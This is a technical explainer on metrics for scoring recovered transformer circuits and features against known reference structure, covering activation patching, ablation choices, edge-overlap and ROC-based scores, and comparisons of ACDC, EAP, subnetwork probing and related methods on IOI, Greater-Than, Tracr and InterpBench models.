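# Metrics for scoring recovered circuits and features against known structure

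## Circuits, features and the known structure they are scored against

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. Its methods produce circuits, which are small parts of a network's wiring that supposedly carry out one behaviour, and features, which are directions in the network's internal vectors that represent some property of the input. Nobody knows the true algorithm of an ordinary network, so nobody can check whether a recovered circuit or feature is correct. Researchers do know the structure of a few networks that they compiled from a program, trained to follow one, or reverse-engineered by hand. On those networks, a metric can measure how closely the recovered circuits and features match the known structure. Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

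### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token position. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and usually an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one number for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

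Heads and MLP blocks never overwrite the vectors; they add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the components exchange information only through it. Write $y_0$ for the token embeddings and $y_j$ for the output of layer $j$, counting attention layers and MLP blocks as separate layers. Layer $i$ then computes

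$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big),$$

which is how Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write it.

Because the stream is a sum, a head in the last layer receives the output of a head in the first layer as a separate term, just as it receives the output of the layer directly below. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I W_O$ a "virtual weight", where $W_O$ is the matrix an earlier component uses to write to the stream and $W_I$ is the matrix a later one uses to read from it. This weight connects the two components directly, however many layers lie between them. The computational graph therefore has an edge from every node to every later node, except that heads within one layer run in parallel and have no edges among themselves. Most transformers also rescale the vector before each read, which is not a linear step. *Can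 Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) points out that circuit methods count this normalisation as part of the receiving component, which keeps the graph exact.

An attention head has three inputs, used to compute queries, keys and values. It computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and the keys determines which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) gave the three inputs separate edges, and later work mostly does the same.

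GPT-2 small therefore has 32,491 edges, the figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A head in layer $l$, counting from 0, has $1 + 13l$ earlier nodes: the embedding, plus twelve heads and an MLP block for every layer below. With three inputs per head, the 144 heads receive 31,320 edges in total. The MLP blocks receive another 1,014 and the logits 157. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the input to the logits.

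Other choices of node give other graphs, so a reference circuit is always defined at a chosen level of detail. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) keeps only the edges between heads, of which GPT-2 small has 28,512. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position, so the same model has between 580,000 and 600,000 edges on short prompts.

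### Corrupted prompts and activation patching

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied the task of indirect object identification, or IOI. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 generated prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

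To find which components produce this behaviour, researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a controlled way. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The grammar, the store and the gift stay the same, so any difference inside the network between the two runs relates to the repeated name. Other corruptions isolate other things. The table adapts a list from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) to the prompt above.

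| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What an experiment can then locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | the answer and its place in the sentence | the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| John, Mary … Mary | the answer, but not its place | the identity of the indirect object only |
| Mary, John … Sally | no name repeats | the detection of a repeated name |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | every name | all components relevant to the task |

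In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix one set of corrupted inputs for everyone because they think the corrupted input in each pair largely defines the task.

Activation patching runs the network on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations. It then runs the network on the clean prompt, but replaces one chosen component's activation with the stored one and recomputes everything downstream. If the logit difference drops from around 3.56 towards zero, the component was carrying something necessary for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether this is enough to restore the right answer.

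Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is still missing.

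Patching a single edge means changing what one receiver gets and leaving the sender's other receivers alone. The same operation makes it possible to run a whole circuit. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues then set the input of every node $v$ to

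$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u .$$

If the circuit contains every edge, this is an ordinary clean run, and if it contains none, this is the corrupted run. If it contains only some edges, the circuit runs with the rest of the network corrupted. The value $z_u$ can differ from the clean activation because node $u$ may have received some corrupted inputs.

Ablation has three common forms. Resample ablation (or interchange intervention) takes the replacement value from another input. Zero ablation, the simplest form, sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and suggest this is because 0 is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a node's average output as a constant term. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the node's average over a set of prompts. A name always repeats in IOI prompts, so an average over them would retain the fact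 that a name repeats, which is half the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of many different insertions. Suppose a node outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next component squares what it receives. Mean ablation gives that component a 0, which it never receives in normal operation, and the result is 0. Resampling gives it either +1 or −1, so the result is always 1, as in an undisturbed run. Those who prefer resampling do so because it uses only activations that the network really produces.

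### Features and sparse autoencoders

Features are a finer unit than heads or MLP blocks, whose output vectors can each carry several pieces of information at once. The usual hypothesis is that a network represents a property such as "this name has occurred before" by a direction $d_k$ in activation space. An activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum of these directions, $x \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$, in which most of the weights $a_k$ are zero for any given input. A network may use more features than its vectors have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular. This overlap is called superposition, and it can make a single coordinate respond to a mixture of unrelated properties. Some features seem to be exceptions to the hypothesis because they are circular and do not fit a single direction.

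The most popular tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a large one. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 .$$

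The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in $f$, so that a few active units must produce the reconstruction. Each unit of $f$ is a latent, the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction, and the set of directions is a dictionary. The objective has no term for how the large network uses its activations. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) observes that latents that people can interpret and that reconstruct the residual stream fairly well need not be the variables the network computes with.

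### Where reference structure comes from

The oldest references are circuits that people found by hand. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small, patching to find the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The core of the circuit is a simple algorithm. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", signal that this name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads move the signal to the end of the sentence and change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks.

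Two other circuits found by hand appear often in the literature. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. According to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), attention heads pass on the start year and late MLP blocks carry out the comparison. The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. In the Docstring task, a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks has to give the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Conmy and colleagues took all three circuits as canonical and tested automatic methods against them. However, the circuits rest on their discoverers' judgement and may be incomplete or wrong.

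Compiled networks remove that doubt about what was built, because the compiler places each operation and the full circuit is therefore known. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Two of these programs serve as standard tests. One reverses a list, and the other, xproportion, computes at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". The input a, x, b, x yields 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. In the compiled network, an MLP block can mark each token as "x" or not, and an attention head can average the marks over the positions so far.

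Tracr networks are less realistic than trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, none of its features are in superposition, and it uses only a small portion of its activations for the task. A discovery method could therefore do well or badly on a Tracr network for reasons that don't apply to trained networks.

Their own answer, InterpBench, is a set of transformers that acquire their weights by gradient descent but have to keep a given circuit. The method is strict interchange intervention training. It starts from a Tracr network and a new transformer with as many layers but up to four heads in each, where Tracr usually has one or two. Every Tracr head gets a randomly chosen partner among the heads of the same layer, and every Tracr MLP block gets the MLP block of that layer. Some heads of the new transformer are left without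 a partner. Training then draws two inputs, a base and a source, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a node of the Tracr network. Run that network on the base input with the node set to its value on the source input, and do the same to the partner node in the new transformer. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. Pick a node of the new transformer that has no partner. Run the transformer on the base input with this node set to its value on the source input, and penalise any departure from the correct output for the base.
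3. Run the new transformer on the base input without interference, and penalise errors.

The second step makes the training strict. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, used only the other two steps. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem with a network that should compute $3x + 2$. The network can give perfect answers, and its partnered nodes can respond correctly to every swap, while nodes outside the intended circuit still influence the output. The strictness penalty prevents most of this influence, but a node outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Zero ablation would remove that constant, so what counts as outside the circuit depends partly on the kind of ablation.

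Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until the models passed every swap test of both kinds on validation data. The full collection has 86 models. Of these, 85 come from Tracr programs, and the other implements a simplified IOI circuit in six layers with four heads each. The models are less varied than their number suggests. When Tan and colleagues sorted the collection in 2026, they set aside 48 models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others.

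InterpBench acknowledges that its models are of little use for testing sparse autoencoders, because each performs one task and has too few features to show superposition. An experimenter can instead generate activations without a network. The experimenter chooses a set of directions, more than the space has dimensions, to represent features. For each artificial example, the experimenter picks a few features at random, gives each a strength, and adds up the corresponding multiples of their directions, perhaps with some noise. A sparse autoencoder trained on the resulting vectors can be scored on how well it recovers the directions, which features were active in each example, and how strongly. But such data builds in the hypothesis that features are directions, along with the experimenter's guesses about how many features there are, how rarely they occur and which occur together.

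Researchers use these references to judge whether a recovery is correct, but they define correctness in different ways. Some require a recovered circuit to contain the reference's connections and no others. Others look first at behaviour and require the circuit, run with everything outside it ablated, to do what the whole network does on the task, whether or not its edges match the reference. Where the algorithm is known, researchers can also check the internal variables. If a method locates the variable "which name is repeated", swapping the value at that location should change the output as the algorithm predicts. A learned dictionary is correct, on the most direct view, if its latents point along the true feature directions.

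## Scoring a circuit by whether its edges match the reference

The most direct way to check a recovered circuit is to compare its edges with those of the reference circuit, counting how many reference edges the method found and how many other edges it added. Conmy and colleagues frame this as asking whether the method identifies the subgraph that runs the underlying algorithm and whether it leaves out components that play no part in the behaviour.

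Scoring circuits by their edges has several advantages. Comparing two lists of edges requires no ablation, so the scoring step does not depend on whether the experimenter prefers to resample, average or insert zeros. Comparison with a complete reference also shows what a circuit is missing. Hanna and colleagues, who prefer to judge circuits by their behaviour, concede that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still lack important components, and that many different circuits may reproduce it equally well. In compiled networks and InterpBench models, the reference also does not depend on anyone's interpretation of an experiment. Gupta and colleagues regard their small models as a minimum test, because a method that cannot find the circuit there will not give trustworthy results in a large language model.

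A drawback of this score is that it requires a reference circuit. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, acknowledge that researchers cannot compute it for a task they do not yet understand, and that mistakes in human-found circuits add noise to it.

### Counting edges

Every edge of the network falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are in both the recovered and reference circuits, false positives (FP) only in the recovered one, false negatives (FN) only in the reference, and true negatives (TN) in neither. The usual scores are ratios of these counts. The last column of the table shows their values for one run of Conmy and colleagues' search method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), on the Greater-Than task.

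| Score | Formula | What it measures | ACDC run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of the reference that the method found | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of the edges outside the reference that the method added | 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of the recovered edges that are in the reference | 1 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.41 |
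| Jaccard overlap | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | shared edges as a share of all edges in either circuit | 0.26 |

In that run ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belong to the manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so the run missed 194 of them. Its precision was therefore 100%, but its recall was only 26%. The 68 edges did cover all five types of component in the manual circuit, so the run recovered the circuit's outline.

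F1 and Jaccard overlap always rank circuits in the same order, because Jaccard overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1). Neither distinguishes missing edges from extra ones. A circuit that contained all 262 reference edges and about 750 wrong ones would also have a Jaccard overlap of 0.26.

The counts also depend on how someone turns a published circuit into a list of edges. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as classes of heads with arrows between the classes. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added all connections between these heads and the MLP blocks, which gave 1,041 edges. The published Greater-Than circuit includes all earlier connections to the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early MLP blocks. Some edges therefore count as true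 by convention, although no experiment tested them individually.

MLP blocks are a problem in the IOI reference because the original study did not intervene on them. Hanna and colleagues left them out of their scoring. Yet when Gupta and colleagues resampled the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the model's answer changed on 99.9% of IOI prompts. They also found that some heads outside the reference circuit affect the answer more than some heads inside it, but a method loses points for reporting those outside heads.

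The reference circuit for the Docstring task changed over time. Its discoverers originally evaluated eight heads. Scored against that list, ACDC had three misses and one false alarm, head 0 of layer 1 (counting from 0). But the discoverers later added that head because it improved the circuit's performance, and Conmy and colleagues report that two of the missed heads are not relevant on the Docstring prompts. The third has a supporting role, and ACDC found it in runs that returned larger circuits.

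### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits can share edges by accident, and large circuits share more than small ones. The standard correction treats the recovered circuit as a random draw. Suppose a network has $|E|$ edges, of which $K$ are in the reference, and someone draws $n$ edges at random without replacement. On average $nK/|E|$ of them will be reference edges. The probability of drawing exactly $k$ follows the hypergeometric distribution,

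$$p(k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{|E|-K}{n-k}}{\binom{|E|}{n}},$$

which Hanna et al. (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, apply to shared edges and to shared nodes. Adding up $p(k)$ for the observed overlap and every larger one gives the p-value of the test. For the Greater-Than run, a random circuit of 68 edges would contain 0.55 reference edges on average, and the chance that all 68 would be reference edges is below $10^{-140}$.

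Such extreme numbers mostly reflect how easy the test is to pass. Random edges are scattered across the network, whereas any sensible method returns connected paths through components that are active on the prompts. *Combining Density and Overlap (CoDO)* (2016), a paper on comparing subgraphs, points out that the hypergeometric test accounts only for the size of the overlap.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, gives a matching baseline for Jaccard overlap. Two random circuits of $k$ edges each share $k^2/|E|$ edges on average, so their expected Jaccard overlap is about

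$$\frac{k}{2|E|-k}.$$

In GPT-2 small, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0031 for circuits of 200 edges and 0.008 for circuits of 500. Mahale generated thousands of IOI circuits under different but defensible analysis settings. Their mean overlap was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level at the median size, but the median pair shared only 4% of its edges. Mahale concludes that beating chance at this scale is weak evidence.

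Circuits for other tasks are a more demanding baseline than chance. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small and often found edge overlaps between 0.05 and 0.15. An overlap of 0.1 between a recovered circuit and its reference is far above chance, but the circuit for an unrelated task might match the reference just as well.

### Scoring a ranking

Many discovery methods score every edge instead of returning a circuit, and the researcher decides how many of the top edges to keep. Each cut-off produces a different circuit, with its own true and false positive rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from strictest to most lenient, and the area under it (AUROC) summarises the whole ranking in one number.

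That area has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one. With $P$ true edges with scores $s_i$ and $N$ false edges with scores $s_j$,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big),$$

where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and a tie counts as half a win. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

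Average precision looks at the ranking from the top. It takes the precision at each rank where a true edge appears and averages these values. If $r_k$ is the rank of the $k$-th true edge,

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}.$$

Average precision and AUROC can differ enormously when true edges are rare. Take a network with 1,000 edges, of which 10 are true, and a method that ranks 20 false edges first and then all 10 true ones. Each true edge outranks 970 of the 990 false edges, so the AUROC is 970/990, or 0.98. But a researcher who keeps the top 10 edges, which is the right number, gets a circuit that is entirely wrong. Precision at 10 edges is 0. The true edges appear at ranks 21 to 30, where precision rises from 1/21 to 10/30, and the average precision is

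$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{21}+\frac{2}{22}+\dots+\frac{10}{30}\right)\approx 0.21.$$

Even the best cut-off, at 30 edges, gives a circuit in which two edges out of three are false.

Reference circuits in language models are sparse. The Greater-Than reference contains 0.8% of GPT-2 small's edges, and the IOI reference contains 3.2%. Suppose a method finds every Greater-Than edge with a false positive rate of only 1%. This result would be close to the ideal corner of a ROC plot, but the recovered circuit would contain about 322 false edges and 262 true ones, so more than half of its edges would be false.

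AUROC is still useful because it does not depend on the share of edges that are true, which makes it easier to compare results between a small compiled network and GPT-2 small. Average precision falls when a network has more irrelevant edges, even if the method separates true from false edges equally well, so each network needs its own baseline. In the example with 1,000 edges, a random ordering would have an average precision of about 0.016, so 0.21 is well above chance. The choice of score depends on how people will use the result. For example, someone who plans to build an explanation from the top 50 edges needs precision at 50.

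Both scores are also computed without checking whether the listed edges form a circuit. An edge does nothing if its sender receives no clean input or if its receiver has no path to the output. Hanna and colleagues remove such edges before they test a circuit. On a subject–verb agreement task, this removed every edge from the circuits that one method produced at sizes of 100 and 200 edges. A ranking can therefore place true edges high and still yield no working circuit at small sizes.

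### Drawing a curve for a method that returns circuits

ACDC does not score edges in a fixed order, so its ROC curve takes more work. The algorithm starts from the full graph $G$ and keeps a current subgraph $H$, which at first is the same as $G$. It visits the nodes from the output back to the input and goes through the edges that enter each node:

1. Remove one edge provisionally, which means feeding the receiver the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
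2. Measure how far the output of $H_{\text{new}}$ is from the output of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical.
3. Drop the edge for good if the divergence has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if $D_{\text{KL}}(G\|H_{\text{new}})-D_{\text{KL}}(G\|H)<\tau$. Otherwise put it back.

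Each value of $\tau$ gives one circuit and therefore one point on the ROC plot. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with many values of $\tau$ to get more points. Whether ACDC drops an edge depends on which edges it has already dropped, so a smaller circuit may not be contained in a larger one, and the circuits do not define a single ranking of the edges.

To turn the points into a curve, Conmy and colleagues first keep only the Pareto frontier, meaning the circuits that no other circuit beats on both rates. Suppose three runs have false and true positive rates of (0.01, 0.6), (0.05, 0.5) and (0.10, 0.8). The second run is excluded because the first found more true edges and added fewer false ones.

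They then connect the remaining points with pessimistic segments. The curve moves right at the height of the lower point and rises only when it reaches the next one, as if every false edge between the two circuits came before every true one. With the empty circuit at (0, 0) and the full graph at (1, 1) as end points, the example has an area of

$$0\times0.01+0.6\times0.09+0.8\times0.90=0.774.$$

Straight lines between the same points would give 0.876. A researcher could defend them because choosing at random between two neighbouring circuits would reach any point between them on average. The pessimistic version counts only circuits that the method returned.

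The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on how many settings someone tried. Under pessimistic segments, random circuits at ten evenly spaced sizes have an expected area of 0.45 before any selection, and a curve with only the two end points has an area of 0. The usual chance level of 0.5 holds for full rankings but not for sparse sweeps. Selecting the Pareto frontier raises the area because it uses the reference to discard bad runs, which isn't possible on a new task with no reference.

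### Turning node scores into edge scores

Two of the methods that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC work on nodes. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to train a mask over the network's components, with an objective that rewards small circuits and agreement with the full model. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate each component's importance and keeps the top $k$. Conmy and colleagues adapted both methods to use corrupted activations.

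To plot methods that score nodes at the edge level, the experimenter counts an edge as recovered if both of its nodes are, so each edge in effect gets the lower of its two nodes' scores. Gupta and colleagues use this rule for SP and call it a simplification.

Scoring each edge by the lower of its two nodes' scores can put edges in the wrong order even when the node scores are sensible. Take a circuit in which node A feeds B and B feeds C, with no true edge from A to C. Suppose a method gives A a score of 0.9, B 0.5 and C 0.8. The true edges A→B and B→C both get 0.5, and the false edge A→C gets 0.8, so the false edge ranks first. Including all three nodes also includes the false edge, so a node method cannot recover a circuit with sparse connections between its nodes. Conmy and colleagues therefore also report node-level AUROC, which is fairer to SP and HISP but less suited to ACDC.

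### ACDC on five tasks

Conmy and colleagues applied the whole protocol to three manual circuits and two compiled ones. The table shows the edge-level AUROC of each method with corrupted activations. The methods optimised KL divergence on the three language tasks and squared distance from the correct output on the two Tracr tasks, whose outputs are not probability distributions.

| Task | Edges in the reference | ACDC | SP | HISP |
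|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Tracr xproportion | 10 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Tracr reverse | 15 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC scores highest on all three language tasks, about 0.05 above SP. Conmy and colleagues also say ACDC wins on the reverse task, but HISP is far ahead in their own figures. On the Tracr tasks, ACDC failed only with corrupted activations and recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation.

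ACDC's lead depends on the metric it optimises. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own measure, such as the logit difference, ACDC's AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than and from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI. SP then came first on Greater-Than with 0.812, and HISP on IOI with 0.836. One reason is that a circuit can outperform the full model on the task. Conmy and colleagues found logit differences above 15 in some recovered IOI circuits, compared with about 4 in the full model. A search that only maximises the logit difference discards edges that lower it, including edges of the "negative" heads in the reference circuit.

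Scoring nodes instead of edges also changes some results. On Docstring, with the task's own measure, ACDC beats SP by 0.972 to 0.942 at edge level but loses by 0.938 to 0.941 at node level. The second gap is tiny, but a lead of a few hundredths may disappear after a reasonable change in the unit being scored. Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC is competitive with gradient-based methods but not robust.

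### Edge attribution patching

ACDC is slow, since it needs a new run of the network for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of corrupting every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge with activation $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the task measure $L$ is

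$$\Delta_e L=(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

EAP scores each edge by $\Delta_e L$, a linear approximation to activation patching. It ranks the edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top $k$. Syed and colleagues plotted the ROC curve over all values of $k$. EAP has to use the task's own measure instead of KL divergence, because KL divergence is at its minimum, 0, in the unablated model. Its gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero.

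Syed and colleagues used the manual circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring as references. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks and the largest average across all three, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest area on the remaining task. In the IOI results, only six edges outside the reference had scores beyond ±0.25. This count is better evidence about the top of the ranking than the area under the curve.

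EAP scored this well even though its estimates of edge effects are poor. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues compared the EAP scores with the effects they measured by actually patching each edge, and found a weak correlation ($R^2=0.27$) and a roughly twofold overestimate. AUROC depends only on the order of the edges, so a systematic overestimate does not lower it, and errors in the order lower it only when they put a false edge above a true one. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that the scores measure how important each edge is.

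Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the reduced graph left by EAP, which worked better on Docstring than EAP alone. The combination has two thresholds, one for each method, and they summarised the results with Youden's J, the largest difference between true and false positive rate at any setting. Like AUROC, this number hides false edges, and it is also 0.98 in the example with 1,000 edges.

Hanna and colleagues modified EAP to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, a technique known as integrated gradients. They compared this version, EAP-IG, with the original by plotting precision against recall for the top 1 to 200 edges. The two did about equally well on the IOI reference, but EAP-IG had better precision and recall on Greater-Than.

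The same study has a real case in which comparing whole rankings favours one method and comparing only the top favours another. Hanna and colleagues used the effects from actual patching as the standard and measured how closely EAP and EAP-IG matched its ordering of the edges. EAP agreed with the standard better over all edges, but EAP-IG generally agreed better among the top 50 or fewer. Hanna and colleagues consider the top of the list more informative because most edges hardly matter to any circuit, and EAP-IG's circuits did preserve more of the model's behaviour.

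### The comparison on InterpBench

The language-task results so far all rely on manual references. Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 16 main InterpBench models, where training had fixed which nodes belong to the circuit. They tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of SP, one that masks nodes and one that masks edges. Training had constrained whole heads, not their separate query, key and value inputs, so they counted a head as recovered if any of those three inputs was recovered.

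Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of methods using the Vargha-Delaney effect size, which is the probability that a random AUROC value from the first method exceeds a random one from the second, with ties counted as half. The statistic therefore has the same form as AUROC. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they treat anything above 0.71 as large.

| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
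| ACDC against EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| ACDC against node SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC against edge SP | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| ACDC against EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |

ACDC clearly beats EAP and node SP. Its advantage over edge SP is statistically significant but negligible. An effect of 0.541 across only 16 models could not be significant in an ordinary test on two separate groups, so the p-values probably come from a test that compares the methods model by model. If so, ACDC did slightly better than edge SP on most models. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, or between EAP-IG and edge SP. They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a non-significant result on 16 models doesn't quite establish that.

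EAP, the overall winner in Syed and colleagues' comparison, comes last here by a wide margin. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap test succeeded. EAP depends entirely on the gradient at the clean input, while EAP-IG also samples other points and seems unaffected. The result is probably better evidence about EAP on this type of network than about EAP in general.

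InterpBench separates methods that the manual circuits could not. Gupta and colleagues note that ACDC and SP looked about equally good on the earlier tasks, but that the InterpBench models show a clear gap between ACDC and node SP. The node-to-edge conversion may explain part of that gap, since edge SP, which needs no conversion, scores close to ACDC. InterpBench circuits also seem harder to find than compiled ones. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the original Tracr network as on the trained InterpBench model in all but five cases.

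### A recent use of the protocol

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to score a newer method, *IBCircuit*, on nodes instead of edges. IBCircuit mixes the output of each attention head with random noise and learns, for all heads at once, how much of the original signal each one has to keep. The training objective penalises both the information that passes through the heads and any change in the model's output. The heads that keep the most signal form the circuit. The method does not need corrupted prompts.

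Bian and colleagues took the manual IOI and Greater-Than circuits as references and varied the size of the recovered circuit from 10% to 100% of the nodes in steps of 10%. As in the ACDC study, they kept the Pareto frontier and drew pessimistic segments. Their method, IBCircuit, outperformed ACDC, SP and a node version of attribution patching on IOI, but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for IBCircuit because many different years are correct answers.

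Class imbalance is much milder at the level of heads, since 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, belong to the IOI circuit. But the smallest circuit in the sweep already contains about 14 heads, so the curve cannot show whether a method ranks the first few correctly. The comparison also puts ACDC at a disadvantage, because ACDC searches for edges and Bian and colleagues had to derive its node scores by adding up the effects of removing each node. They compared edge-level circuits by how well they preserved the model's output, without using the references.

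## Scoring a circuit by whether it preserves the model's behaviour

Researchers can also score a circuit without a reference circuit. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the resulting output with the full model's. The circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model on the task.

Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole network. If the circuit behaves differently from the model, an explanation of the circuit may be misleading about the model. Testing faithfulness requires only prompts, corrupted prompts and a measure of success, so Mueller and colleagues can test circuits in Llama-3.1 8B on school science questions, a task with no reference circuit. The test also avoids gaps in manual references, such as the unexamined MLP blocks in the IOI study.

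### Normalised faithfulness

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as $|F(M)-F(C)|$, where $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when circuit $C$ runs on IOI prompts and $F(M)$ is the average for the full model. For their circuit, this was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Some tasks measure success in logits and others in probabilities, so these differences are hard to compare across tasks. Hanna and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues use a ratio instead:

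$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the task measure, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means it matches the model.

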